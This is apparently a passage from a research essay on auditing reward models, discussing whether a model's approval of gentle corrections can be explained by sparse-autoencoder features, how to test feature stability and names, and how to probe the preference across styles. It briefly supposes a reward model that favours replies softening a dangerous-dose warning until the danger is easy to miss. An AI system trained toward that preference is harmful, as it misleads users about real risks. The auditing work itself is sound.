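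Whether an approval counts as primitive depends on which features a researcher lists and how accurate an explanation must be. Once those are fixed, whether the list explains the approval is a matter of fact, and the researcher can be wrong about it. Even an approval that the list fails to explain has some explanation, because the base model and training produced it, so no approval is primitive in the strongest sense.

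### What an auditor would do differently

An auditor who looks for drivers should report how much of the score gap they explain on new pairs and how much they leave unexplained. If the drivers come from a sparse autoencoder, the auditor should train several and keep the features that recur. Training several takes a lot of compute, but Lim and Dasari (2026) found in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* that six easily computed statistics from a single run predict which features will recur, at least for one common autoencoder design. The best single predictor was how closely other features' directions crowd around a feature, with crowded features more likely to recur. Recurrence doesn't show that a feature's name is right, so the auditor also needs to test the name with rewrites of the responses.

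An auditor who treats the approval as primitive still has to find out where it holds, by testing the reward model on gentle and curt corrections in many styles and on many subjects, including cases where gentleness could do harm. If a user is about to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, and the reward model prefers a reply that softens the warning so much that the danger is easy to miss, the developers need to fix that preference whether or not anyone knows the driver. The auditor should also record which features the search covered, so that someone with a better list can reopen the question. The tests should be repeated whenever the developers retrain the model.
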